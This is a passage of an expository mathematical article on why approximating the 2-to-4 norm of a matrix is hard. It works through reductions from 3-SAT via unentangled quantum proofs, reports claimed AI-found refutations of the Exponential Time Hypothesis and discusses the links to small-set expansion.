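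The K vectors may differ, so a third test, the swap test, compares the first vector u with another one, v, chosen at random. Let u ⊗ v be their tensor product, the vector of all products uᵢvⱼ. The test accepts with probability (1 + (u·v)²)/2, which is the squared length of the part of u ⊗ v that stays the same when the two factors are swapped. To allow for small differences between the vectors, the paper's collision argument sets the number of copies to 32 times the square root of the number of outcomes, instead of 830.

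The verifier, the algorithm that performs these checks, chooses one of the three tests at random. If the formula is satisfiable, some choice of K vectors always passes, and if it is unsatisfiable, every choice fails with at least a constant probability.

This guarantee requires the vectors to be unentangled, meaning that their joint vector is a product u₁ ⊗ u₂ ⊗ … ⊗ u_K. Most unit vectors in the joint space, which has t^K coordinates, do not have this form, and some of them could pass every swap test without ever producing a collision. Aaronson and colleagues also explain why this restriction is unlikely to be removable. Without it, the highest acceptance probability would be the largest eigenvalue of a matrix with t^K rows, where t^K is exp(√s · polylog s). Computing that eigenvalue would solve 3-SAT in about the same time, contrary to ETH. The hardness in this reduction comes from having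 to maximize only over product vectors.

Proofs can also consist of just two vectors of polynomial dimension. Blier and Tapp found such a proof that a graph can be coloured with three colours, but for a graph with n vertices, their test detects a false proof with probability only about 1/n⁶. Le Gall, Nakagawa and Nishimura later raised the probability to about 1/n. Barak and colleagues start from this version to prove that approximation within a factor of 1 + 1/poly is NP-hard. For a constant gap, they use the longer vectors.

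### From many vectors to two

A quartic can be quadratic in each of only two vectors, but the test above uses K. *Testing product states, quantum Merlin-Arthur games and tensor optimisation* (Harrow and Montanaro, 2010) supplies the third step, which replaces the K vectors with two long vectors x and y, each of which should equal the whole product u₁ ⊗ … ⊗ u_K. With probability ½, the verifier runs the original tests on one of the two. Otherwise it checks that x and y are products.

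This check, the product test, applies the swap test to each of the K pairs of corresponding factors and accepts if all K swap tests accept. It has a simple description if x = y and K = 2. Arrange the coordinates of x in a matrix, which has rank one exactly when x is a product. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of this matrix, their squares add up to 1, and the test accepts with probability

(1 + σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)/2.

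A product has one nonzero singular value and passes with probability 1. Two equal singular values give a probability of ¾, and many equal ones give a probability close to ½.

Harrow and Montanaro prove that if the squared inner product of x with the nearest product vector is 1 − η, the test accepts two copies of x with probability at most 1 − (11/512)η. The same bound holds for every K and in all dimensions. K grows with the formula, so a bound that weakened with K would lose the constant gap.

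The step still shrinks that gap considerably. If the K-vector test accepts an unsatisfiable formula with probability at most p, the two-vector test is guaranteed to accept it with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)²/100. Even if p is almost 0, this bound is about 0.99, compared with an acceptance probability of 1 for a satisfiable formula.

Repeating the test should widen the gap again, but repetition can fail for tests on unentangled vectors. Each of the two long vectors may be entangled across the repetitions, and passing one repetition can then entangle the parts of the two vectors used in the next. *Entanglement Theory and the Quantum Simulation of Many-Body Physics* (2008) lists as an open question whether repetition can be made to work in general, and Aaronson and colleagues could answer it at the time only by assuming an unproven conjecture.

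The product test also solves this problem. Its acceptance probability is a quadratic form in x ⊗ y with a matrix M whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. Harrow and Montanaro show that for their test M is a sum of terms Pᵢ ⊗ Qᵢ, where Pᵢ acts on the first vector, Qᵢ acts on the second, and neither has a negative eigenvalue. When a repetition accepts through one of these terms, the remaining parts of the two vectors are still unentangled with each other. The next repetition therefore also accepts with probability at most 0.99, and 69 repetitions reduce the bound to ½. The repetitions multiply the number of qubits by 69, which the polylog factor absorbs, so each vector now has D = exp(√s · polylog s) coordinates.

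### The acceptance probability as a tensor norm

The fourth step only changes the description. The highest acceptance probability is

h(M) = the maximum of (u ⊗ v)ᵀ M (u ⊗ v) over unit vectors u and v.

Since M has no negative eigenvalues, this form is a sum of squares T₁(u, v)² + T₂(u, v)² + …, where each Tᵢ is linear in u and in v. For fixed u and v, the square root of the sum is the largest value of w₁T₁(u, v) + w₂T₂(u, v) + … over unit vectors w. So h(M) is the square of the injective tensor norm of a form in u, v and w.

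Quantum theorists describe the same maximum as a maximum over separable states, which are weighted averages of the matrices uuᵀ ⊗ vvᵀ. The value of M's form on such an average cannot exceed its largest value on a single term, so maximizing over the averages still gives h(M). The problem is therefore to maximize a linear function over a convex set. It is hard, though such problems are usually easy, because even deciding whether a given matrix belongs to the set is hard. Harrow and Montanaro list 13 equivalent versions of the problem, including one about the energy of certain quantum systems with many particles. They list the 2-to-4 norm separately, as equivalent up to a change in the gap.

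### From a general quartic to a sum of fourth powers

The form above is a quartic in u and v together. It has terms such as uᵢ²vⱼ² but none such as uᵢ⁴, so it is not a sum of fourth powers. Adding a constant, as for the clique quartic, would not help here, because the constant can be far larger than the gap. Barak and colleagues note that straightforward conversions magnify errors by a polynomial factor. For the fifth step they build a different network, with more inputs.

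The new network takes a vector z with D² coordinates, one for each pair of a coordinate of u and a coordinate of v. Let √M be the matrix without negative eigenvalues whose square is M. Each hidden unit belongs to a pair of vectors a and b with D coordinates each, and its weight vector is √M(a ⊗ b). If X is the vector √M z arranged as a D × D matrix, the hidden unit computes aᵀXb. Now let a and b be random vectors with complex Gaussian entries. With suitable scaling, the average of |aᵀXb|⁴ is

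½(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² + ½(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …),

where the σᵢ are the singular values of X. If √M z has length 1, this is the probability that it passes the product test.

If the formula is satisfiable, some product u ⊗ v passes the two-vector test with certainty. Since no eigenvalue of M exceeds 1, M must leave u ⊗ v unchanged, and so must √M. Choosing z = u ⊗ v gives an X whose only nonzero singular value is 1, and the output is 1.

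Suppose the formula is unsatisfiable, so h(M) is at most ½. The matrix √M cannot lengthen z, so the σᵢ² add up to at most 1. The largest singular value σ₁ is the largest inner product of √M z with a product u ⊗ v. This equals the inner product of z with √M(u ⊗ v), whose squared length is at most h(M), so σ₁² is at most ½. The sum of the σᵢ⁴ is at most σ₁² times the sum of the σᵢ², and so at most ½. The output is therefore at most ½ + ¼ = ¾ for every unit input. √M shortens inputs that are close to a product, and the product test reduces the output for the others.

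A finite list of vectors with the same fourth-order averages can replace the Gaussian ones. By the count of Barak and colleagues, the network then has D⁴ hidden units for its D² inputs. The complex numbers go away as well. If a hidden unit has real part p and imaginary part q, its contribution is (p² + q²)², and

6(p² + q²)² = (p + q)⁴ + (p − q)⁴ + 4p⁴ + 4q⁴.

Four real hidden units can therefore replace one complex unit. No output weight is negative, so the problem is hard even without the subtraction that general quartics allow.

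The fifth step raises the size to a fixed power and shrinks the gap. The largest output is now 1 in one case and at most ¾ in the other, so the norms, which are the fourth roots of these values, differ by a factor of only about 1.07. Barak and colleagues state their lemma with the factor ¾ for the norm itself, but they prove it for the norm's fourth power. This difference changes only the number of copies in the final step, by a factor of about four, so the theorem still holds.

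### Amplification by tensor powers

The tensor product A ⊗ B of two networks has an input for each pair of inputs and a hidden unit for each pair of hidden units. The weight vector of unit (i, j) is aᵢ ⊗ bⱼ. The 2-to-4 norm of A ⊗ B equals the norm of A times the norm of B. If A is the three-unit network from the first section, whose largest output is 4.5, then A ⊗ A has four inputs, nine hidden units and a largest output of 4.5² = 20.25.

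One direction is immediate: if x and y are the best inputs for A and B, the input x ⊗ y produces the product of the two outputs. For the other direction, arrange any unit input of A ⊗ B as a matrix X with columns x₁, x₂, …. Hidden unit (i, j) computes aᵢᵀXbⱼ, the value of B's unit j on the vector Xᵀaᵢ. For a fixed i, the fourth powers of these values add up to at most the fourth power of B's norm times the fourth power of the length of Xᵀaᵢ. Let S be the sum of these fourth powers of lengths over all i. The squared length of Xᵀaᵢ is (aᵢ·x₁)² + (aᵢ·x₂)² + …, so the triangle inequality gives

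√S ≤ √(Σᵢ(aᵢ·x₁)⁴) + √(Σᵢ(aᵢ·x₂)⁴) + …

Each term on the right is at most the squared norm of A times the squared length of the column. The squared lengths of the columns add up to 1, so S is at most the fourth power of A's norm, which completes the proof.

With k copies of the network from the fifth step, the largest output is 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most (¾)^k for an unsatisfiable one. Ten copies separate the outputs by a factor of more than 16, and so the norms by a factor of more than 2. Separating the norms by a factor of 10, which means separating the outputs by a factor of 10,000, requires 33 copies. The number of copies needed for a norm factor of γ is proportional to log γ. Dividing the matrix by the smaller of the two bounds then gives the gap problem for γ.

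### The size of the matrix

The following table lists the overhead of each step. In the first row, the last two columns give the largest fraction of clauses that an assignment can satisfy, and in the other rows they give the largest acceptance probability or network output.

| Object | Size | Formula satisfiable | Formula unsatisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated formula | t = s · polylog s variables | 1 | a constant below 1 |
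| Test on about √t vectors | t coordinates each | 1 | a constant below 1 |
| Test on two vectors, after repetition | D = exp(√s · polylog s) coordinates each | 1 | ½ |
| Network | D² complex inputs | 1 | ¾ |
| Its k-th tensor power | D^(2k) complex inputs | 1 | (¾)^k |

Since k is proportional to log γ, the final matrix has size

N = exp(√s · polylog s · log γ),

and building it takes time polynomial in N. This is the exact form of the theorem that Barak and colleagues prove.

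When γ is constant, the polylog absorbs the factor log γ. An algorithm that decides the gap problem in time N^c, for any fixed c, would then solve 3-SAT in time exp(c · √s · polylog s), which is 2^o(s) and contradicts ETH. The conclusion holds for every constant norm factor, and therefore for every constant output factor. The argument only needs the weaker assumption that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time exp(√s · polylog s).

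This argument uses only the growth of the running time. For the formula with a million variables, the joint vector of 830 copies of the sign vector already has 2^16,600 coordinates, so nobody could write down the matrix. The theorem does not show that any particular matrix of practical size is hard.

For the amplified statement, let γ grow with the matrix and set log γ = (log N)^ε. The formula for N becomes

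(log N)^(1−ε) = √s · polylog s,

so log N is s^(1/(2(1−ε))), up to polylog factors. An algorithm that runs in time exp((log N)^(1+δ)) would solve 3-SAT in time exp(s^a · polylog s), where a = (1 + δ)/(2(1 − ε)). This contradicts ETH if a is below 1, which means 1 + δ < 2 − 2ε, or 2ε + δ < 1.

The time bound thus weakens as the factor grows. With ε close to 0 and δ close to 1, even a constant factor requires nearly N^(log N) steps. With δ close to 0 and ε close to ½, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a norm factor of exp((log N)^0.49). Hopkins and Tiegel round this to 2^√(log N). Such a factor grows faster than any power of log N but more slowly than any fixed power of N, so the theorem does not rule out a polynomial-time algorithm with a norm factor of N^0.01.

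The corresponding output factor is exp(4(log N)^ε). For large N, increasing ε slightly compensates for the 4 in the exponent, so the condition 2ε + δ < 1 is the same for an output factor of exp((log N)^ε).

The hardness also extends to the hypercontractive setting, where the norm compares hidden values with their own mean square. Barak and colleagues give the hard matrix a small weight and combine it with many random Gaussian rows. In expectation norms, the random rows give a mean square near 1 and a mean fourth power near 3 for every unit input. Further adjustments make the combined matrix a projection. Its norm is close to the fourth root of 3, about 1.32, if the formula is unsatisfiable, and above any chosen constant if it is satisfiable. So if ETH holds for randomized algorithms, no polynomial-time algorithm can test even coarsely whether a few hidden units can dominate the activity.

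### Why the bound is only quasi-polynomial

For a constant factor, log N is about √s, so s is about (log N)². Trying all 2^s assignments then takes N^(log N) steps, up to factors of log log N in the exponent. An approximation algorithm with that running time would solve 3-SAT no faster than exhaustive search, so it would not contradict ETH. As Hopkins and Tiegel point out, a constant-factor algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time is still possible.

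A shorter encoding gives a stronger bound. Suppose the two vectors had ℓ qubits each instead of about √s, so that log N is about ℓ. With ℓ = s, a polynomial-time algorithm for the norm would solve 3-SAT in 2^O(s) steps, which is no contradiction. With ℓ = s^(1/3), the same argument would rule out constant-factor approximation in time up to about exp((log N)³). With ℓ proportional to log s, the matrix would have polynomial size, and assuming P ≠ NP would be enough to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm.

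There is some reason to think that √s is the limit of this method. Chen and Drucker found a version of the many-vector test in which the verifier measures each vector separately before combining the results. *Quantum de Finetti Theorems under Local Measurements with Applications* (2012) argues that this protocol is optimal under ETH. For two vectors and unrestricted tests, the question is open, and the answer depends on how hard the norm is to approximate. If the norm can be approximated within a constant factor in time N^O(log N), then an encoding in ℓ qubits gives a 3-SAT algorithm that runs in time about exp(ℓ²). Under ETH, ℓ could then not be much smaller than √s.

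### What a better algorithm would mean for QMA(2)

QMA(2) is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have two unentangled quantum proofs, each with polynomially many qubits, that a quantum computer can check in polynomial time with a small probability of error. The class with a single proof is QMA. The product test can be used to reduce any larger polynomial number of proofs to two. It is not known whether two proofs are more powerful than one.

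For a problem of size n, the verifier's test corresponds to a matrix M whose size is exponential in a polynomial of n. With one proof, the best acceptance probability is M's largest eigenvalue, which a classical computer can find in time polynomial in the size of M, so QMA is contained in EXP, the class of problems that take at most exponential time. With two proofs, the best acceptance probability is h(M), the maximum over product vectors. The difference between QMA and QMA(2) is much like the difference between a network with a single squaring layer and a quartic network.

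Harrow and Montanaro give NEXP, the exponential-time analogue of NP, as an upper bound for QMA(2). A NEXP machine can guess the two vectors, write out all their coordinates and compute the acceptance probability. A constant-factor algorithm for the 2-to-4 norm would replace the guess with a computation, and quasi-polynomial time would be fast enough to place QMA(2) in EXP. If N is exponential in a polynomial of n, then any fixed power of log N is a polynomial in n, so a quasi-polynomial algorithm would take exponential time. Hopkins and Tiegel name this placement as a consequence of such an algorithm, and ETH does not exclude it.

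## What remains if the exponential time hypothesis is false

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than ETH allows. If either algorithm is correct, ETH is false, and the hardness theorem of Barak and colleagues from the previous section can no longer assume it. The theorem would still hold under a weaker assumption, because its proof only needs 3-SAT to take longer than exp(√s · polylog s), and both algorithms are far slower than that.

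### How slow 3-SAT has to be

Barak and colleagues remark that assumptions weaker than ETH suffice. We can estimate how much weaker from the size of their matrix, though this calculation is not from their paper. Suppose that formulas with s variables and a number of clauses proportional to s take time about exp(s^c) to solve. ETH is the case c = 1. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the norm within a constant factor would solve these formulas in time exp(√s · polylog s). If c is greater than ½, this is faster than exp(s^c) for large s, so no such algorithm can exist. If c is less than ½, the reduction gives no contradiction. At exactly ½, the answer depends on the polylog factors.

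A shorter encoding, with s^b qubits instead of about √s, would lower the threshold to b.

For the amplified theorem, with norm factors of exp((log N)^ε) and running times of exp((log N)^(1+δ)), the exponent a = (1 + δ)/(2(1 − ε)) from the previous section now has to be below c instead of 1, which means

1 + δ < 2c(1 − ε).

For c = 1 the condition becomes 2ε + δ < 1, as in the published theorem. Other values of c give the limits below, first for polynomial-time algorithms (δ close to 0) and then for constant norm factors (ε close to 0).

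| c | Impossible norm factors in polynomial time | Impossible running times for a constant norm factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp((log N)^ε) for ε < 0.50 | exp((log N)^p) for p < 2 |
| 0.9 | exp((log N)^ε) for ε < 0.44 | exp((log N)^p) for p < 1.8 |
| 0.75 | exp((log N)^ε) for ε < 0.33 | exp((log N)^p) for p < 1.5 |
| 0.6 | exp((log N)^ε) for ε < 0.16 | exp((log N)^p) for p < 1.2 |
| below 0.5 | no conclusion | no conclusion |

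Even if 3-SAT took only exp(s^0.6) steps, no polynomial-time algorithm could approximate the norm within a constant factor.

### The claimed running times

OpenAI's manuscript describes a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a formula whose clauses have at most k literals, for any fixed k. A formula is satisfiable if the count is not zero, so the algorithm also solves 3-SAT. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, give its two main bounds. Up to polynomial factors, the running time for s variables is 2^O(s · log log s/√log s) in general and 2^O(s/√log s) if the number of clauses is at most a constant times s.

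Anthropic published a separate manuscript a few hours later. Its algorithm takes time 2^O(m/√log m) for a formula with m clauses, according to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues give both companies' algorithms the same bound, 2^O(s · log log s/√log s), for a general formula with s variables.

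The reduction to the norm starts from formulas with proportionally many clauses, so the relevant exponent is s/√log s. This is smaller than s by a factor of √log s, but an algorithm at the threshold would have to reduce the exponent by a factor of about √s. For s = 10¹⁰⁰, √log s is about 15 and √s is 10⁵⁰. If we ignore the hidden constant and write s/√log s as s^c, c is about 0.988 at this size and approaches 1 as s grows. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) also notes that the reported algorithms do not save a fixed power of s. The hardness theorem for the norm therefore still holds despite both algorithms.

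OpenAI also released a version of its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes ETH. Whatever its exact form, this bound gives a longer running time, so it is even further from exp(√s · polylog s).

Neither algorithm is practical. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to their number of variables, and found that the guaranteed running time stays above 2^s unless the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. This does not matter for ETH, which only concerns how the running time grows. The hardness theorem for the norm is also asymptotic.

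### How the algorithm counts, and why it saves so little

Dias and Lima explain one of the methods in OpenAI's manuscript using an example with three variables and two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression a + b − ab is 1 when "a or b" holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the expressions for the two clauses and adding the products over all eight assignments gives the number of satisfying assignments, which is 5.

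If the clauses had no variable in common, this sum would factor into two smaller sums. To separate the clauses, the algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause by (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number. The sum becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause involves only x₃, so the sum factors as 3 × 1 = 3. A line with slope −2 and value 3 at T = 1 has value 5 at T = 0, which is the count for the original formula.

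For a large formula, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree in T. The algorithm reconstructs this polynomial from its values and derivatives at several points where the variables split into nearly independent groups. The groups still depend on each other, but only through a few summary values, such as the number of true variables in a group. The algorithm tries all combinations of these values, and all assignments within each group.

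The number of groups, r, is only about √log s/(log log s)². A group can contain 2s/r variables, so trying all its assignments takes 2^(2s/r) steps. This reduces the exponent by a factor of roughly r. OpenAI's sharper bounds come from a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network, but it also reduces the exponent by a factor of only about √log s.

To reach the threshold for the norm, the first method would need groups of about √s variables. Dias and Lima prove that the simplest form of this method, in which the algorithm evaluates the clauses directly, takes at least 2^Ω(√s) steps on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. Here Ω(√s) means at least a constant times √s, and steps are counted in a model based on OpenAI's evaluation procedure. The best upper bound for such formulas is 2^O(s(log log s)²/√log s), and the true number of steps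 could be anywhere between the two bounds.

The lower end of this range is at the threshold, so the limit would not preserve the hardness theorem if someone extended the method to run in time 2^O(√s) on all formulas. The limit also does not apply to the table method or to a variant that replaces clauses with parity checks. It remains a conjecture that no algorithm runs in time exp(√s · polylog s).

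### The assumption that replaces ETH

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. SH states that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm running in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))) decides whether a formula of length L, with clauses of any width, is satisfiable. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to Weak ETH, the assumption that for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT on s variables in time O(2^(s^(1−ε))). Under Weak ETH, every c below 1 is a valid lower bound in the notation above. *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) describes Weak ETH as surviving the refutation of ETH.

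The amplified theorem for the norm still holds in full under SH. If 2ε + δ < 1, then 1 + δ < 2c(1 − ε) for some c < 1. For example, ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1 only require c to be greater than 0.917.

Other results become slightly weaker. In the densest k-subgraph problem, the task is to find k vertices of an n-vertex graph with as many edges as possible between them. Under ETH, Pasin Manurangsi ruled out polynomial-time approximation within a factor of n^(1/(log log n)^C), for some constant C. Under Weak ETH, his result rules out only the smaller factor 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), for every constant ε > 0.

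Brunner and colleagues also give a general rule for gap problems. Let L now be the number of variables plus the number of clauses. If a reduction from 3-SAT to a gap problem takes time 2^O(L^α) for some fixed α below 1, then a polynomial-time algorithm for the gap problem would contradict SH. The reduction to the 2-to-4 norm problem satisfies this condition for every α above ½.

A 3-SAT formula with s variables can have on the order of s³ clauses. Applying the reduction directly to such a formula would produce a matrix of size exp(s^1.5 · polylog s), and even a fast algorithm for the norm would then be slower than trying all assignments. Sparsification avoids this by replacing the formula, for any η between 0 and 1, with 2^O(s^(1−η)) formulas that have O(s^(1+Cη)) clauses each, where C is a constant of at least 1. The original formula is satisfiable if at least one of the new ones is.

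Running a polynomial-time algorithm for the norm on all the resulting matrices would take time

exp(O(s^(1−η)) + s^((1+Cη)/2) · polylog s).

For small η, both exponents of s are below 1, so the algorithm would contradict Weak ETH. If we assume only that 3-SAT needs time exp(s^c) for one fixed c, where s is the number of variables, the same argument requires c > (C + 1)/(C + 2), which is at least ⅔. The threshold of ½ applies to formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to their number of variables.

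The hypercontractive version of the theorem requires SH to hold for randomized algorithms too. Brunner and colleagues formulate this stronger hypothesis and show that their equivalences also hold for it.

In case SH is also false, they suggest assuming only that satisfiability takes at least about 2^(L^β) steps for some positive β. This would still rule out quasi-polynomial algorithms for satisfiability, but it would imply hardness for the norm only if β were greater than ½.

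### The state of the verification

According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and the Lean check was complete the next day. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives the same date for its core algorithm, which it says an internal Claude model found without human input. Anthropic also published Lean files.

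Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, lead an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. Enter.co reports that the three warned against treating their participation as certification of the proof. They asked OpenAI for all its raw data, and the company agreed to publish it and fund a conference. Paturi told AFP that "a company's announcement cannot substitute for the community's assessment" (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

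Lean can check that each step of a proof follows from the previous ones, but a person still has to confirm that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. For a running-time bound, this includes checking how the code counts computational steps. Tamindir quotes Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology as saying this comparison is needed, although he expects the proof to survive the review. In late October, Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reported that no human had yet analysed all the material.

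The reviewers do not appear to have published a verdict by early December 2026. Papers from November disagree about how settled the matter is. Brunner and colleagues write that ETH is false, while *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* still refers to "reported" algorithms and makes a result conditional on one of OpenAI's theorems. The outcome makes little difference for the norm. If both proofs fail, ETH is an open conjecture again and the theorem stands as published, and if either is correct, the theorem holds under SH.

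### Why a faster 3-SAT algorithm does not approximate the norm

A fast algorithm for 3-SAT helps with the norm problem only if that problem can be translated efficiently into 3-SAT. Such a translation exists in principle, because a 3-SAT formula can describe the computation that checks whether a unit vector has a large output.

The difficulty is the size of the formula. Checking the vector requires computing Ax, which takes n · d multiplications for a matrix with n rows and d columns, so a direct translation needs at least about nd variables, or d² for a square matrix. The claimed algorithms would then take 2^(d^(2−o(1))) steps, where o(1) tends to zero.

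Exhaustive search is faster. There is a list of 5^d unit vectors such that every point on the sphere is within distance ½ of a vector in the list. By the triangle inequality, the largest 4-norm of Ax for x in the list is at least half the 2-to-4 norm of A.

*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes a similar obstacle for several graph problems. A subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT carries over to vertex cover and independent set because they translate into 3-SAT with the number of variables roughly proportional to the number of vertices. If the solution also has to be connected, a natural translation of a graph with n vertices uses about n log n variables. The extra log n factor is larger than the saving in the claimed algorithms, so they no longer give subexponential time.

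A much faster 3-SAT algorithm could undercut the hardness theorem without giving a useful algorithm for the norm. If 3-SAT took exp(s^0.4) steps, the reduction would no longer show hardness for any constant factor. But translating the norm problem directly into 3-SAT would give an algorithm that takes about exp(d^0.8) steps, which is still far from polynomial. Computing the norm exactly would remain NP-hard, and the main evidence against coarse approximation would come from small-set expansion.

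## The link to small sets that few edges leave

Small-set expansion, a graph problem, reduces in polynomial time to approximating the 2-to-4 norm. If small-set expansion is NP-hard, as Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer conjectured in 2010, then no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm within any constant factor unless P = NP. This argument does not use ETH, so the claimed refutations do not affect it.

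### Expansion and two conjectures

In a graph where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, the measure of a set S of vertices is the fraction of all vertices it contains. The expansion of S, written Φ(S), is the probability that a random neighbour of a random vertex in S lies outside S. For example, if everyone in a social network has 100 friends, and members of a club have on average 95 friends inside it, the club has expansion 0.05. A random 1% of the network has expansion of about 0.99.

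A graph is a small-set expander if every set of small measure has expansion close to 1. Its large sets may still expand badly. For example, two separate copies of a small-set expander together form a small-set expander, although no edge leaves either copy.

Barak's *SOS Lecture 6* states a version of the small-set expansion hypothesis (SSEH). The conjecture is that, for every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish n-vertex graphs in which some set of n/log n vertices has expansion at most ε from those in which every set of at most n/log n vertices has expansion at least 1 − ε. The more usual version uses sets whose measure is a constant depending on ε, and known reductions show that the two versions are equivalent.

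The Unique Games Conjecture (UGC), which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns systems of two-variable equations modulo k, such as x₃ − x₇ = 5. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, it is easy to find, because the value of one variable determines the value of every variable that shares an equation with it, and there are only k values to try. But according to the UGC, for every ε > 0 and large enough k, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations from systems in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ε.

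The two problems are similar because a system of equations can be turned into a graph, with a vertex for each pair of a variable and a value, and an edge between two pairs if together they satisfy an equation. An assignment picks one of the k values for each variable, so it corresponds to a set containing a 1/k fraction of the vertices. If the assignment satisfies almost all equations, few edges leave this set. But other small sets can also have few edges leaving them, such as the set of all k values of a small group of variables that share few equations with the rest, so finding a small set that few edges leave does not necessarily give an assignment.

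Raghavendra and Steurer reduced small-set expansion to Unique Games, so SSEH implies the UGC. Barak thinks the two conjectures are very likely equivalent, but nobody has proved that the UGC implies SSEH.

### The network of a graph

Let W be the matrix that replaces the value at each vertex with the average of its neighbours' values. Its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and constant functions have eigenvalue 1. For a threshold λ, such as ½, the top eigenspace consists of all linear combinations of eigenvectors with eigenvalue at least λ. Let d be its dimension, and let A be the n × d matrix whose columns are d perpendicular eigenvectors that span it, each scaled to mean square 1.

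This section uses expectation norms throughout. The network of A has one hidden unit for each vertex. Its inputs are the coefficients of the eigenvectors, and its hidden values form a function on the graph. Every unit input produces hidden values with mean square 1, so the 2-to-4 norm of A measures how spiky a function in the top eigenspace can be.

In a graph made of 10,000 separate cliques with 100 vertices each, the functions with eigenvalue 1 are those constant on every clique. All other eigenvalues are negative, so d is 10,000. If we use the indicators of the cliques as eigenvectors, A is the matrix from the first section that multiplies each input by √d, with every row repeated 100 times. Its norm is d to the power 1/4, which is 10. A function that is a nonzero constant on one clique and zero elsewhere attains this maximum.

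The indicator of a set is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. If the set has measure δ, the ratio of the indicator's 4-norm to its 2-norm is δ^(−1/4), by the calculation for spikes in the first section. For δ = 0.0001, the ratio is 10.

### Why a set with few leaving edges makes the norm large

If only a few edges leave the set S, most but not all of its indicator f is in the top eigenspace. Write f = g + h, where g is in the top eigenspace and h is perpendicular to it. Let p be the share of f's mean square that comes from g.

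The mean of f·Wf is the probability that a random vertex and a random neighbour of it both lie in S, which is δ(1 − Φ(S)). Since W maps each eigenvector to a multiple of itself, this mean is the sum of the means of g·Wg and h·Wh. The first is at most pδ, because no eigenvalue exceeds 1, and the second is at most λ(1 − p)δ. Dividing by δ gives

1 − Φ(S) ≤ p + λ(1 − p).

For Φ(S) = 0.1 and λ = ½, p must be at least 0.8.

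It remains to check that g is still spiky, since removing h could have flattened it. Let κ be the 2-to-4 norm of A. Because g and h are perpendicular, the mean of g² equals the mean of f·g. By Hölder's inequality, this is at most the 4/3-norm of f times the 4-norm of g. The 4/3-norm of f is δ^(3/4), and the 4-norm of g is at most κ times its 2-norm. Since the mean of g² is pδ, it follows that

κ ≥ √p · δ^(−1/4).

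If a set has measure 0.0001 and expansion 0.1, the norm is therefore at least 8.9, compared with at least 10 if no edges leave the set. This means that for some unit input, the mean fourth power of the output is at least 6,400.

Combining the two inequalities gives a lower bound on the expansion of every set of measure δ:

Φ(S) ≥ (1 − λ)(1 − κ²√δ).

A bound on the norm thus proves that all sufficiently small sets expand. Barak and colleagues include a proof of this direction, which they credit to earlier work.

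### The noisy cube

The vertices of the noisy cube are the 2^ℓ patterns of ℓ signs. A random step from a pattern flips each sign independently with a small probability, here 5%. The graph is weighted, since some neighbours are more likely than others, but the definitions above still apply.

Large sets in this graph can expand badly. The patterns whose first sign is plus have measure ½, and a random step leaves this set with probability 0.05. If the first 27 signs must all be plus, the measure is 2^(−27), or about 7.5 × 10⁻⁹. A step stays in this smaller set only if it flips none of the 27 signs, which has probability 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25, so the expansion is about 0.75. We can bound the norm to rule out sets of this size with much smaller expansion.

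After a random step, each sign is on average 0.9 times its old value. A product of j different signs is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9^j. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, the top eigenspace for λ = ½ consists of the polynomials of degree at most 6 in the signs.

The bound of 9^k from the first section, on the mean fourth power of a polynomial of degree k with mean square 1, makes the norm at most 9^(k/4) = 3^(k/2). Its proof removes one sign at a time. Write the polynomial as x₁g + h, where neither g nor h contains x₁ and g has degree at most k − 1. Odd powers of x₁ average to zero, so the mean fourth power is

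mean(g⁴) + 6·mean(g²h²) + mean(h⁴).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the mean of g²h² is at most the square root of mean(g⁴)·mean(h⁴). If a and b are the mean squares of g and h, and the bound already holds for polynomials with fewer variables, the whole expression is at most

9^k (a²/9 + 2ab + b²) ≤ 9^k (a + b)².

Since a + b is the mean square of the original polynomial, this completes the proof. The bound is not always tight, since for k = 1 it is 9, while the formula for the sign matrix in the first section gives 3. But the bound does not depend on ℓ, so it holds for cubes of every dimension.

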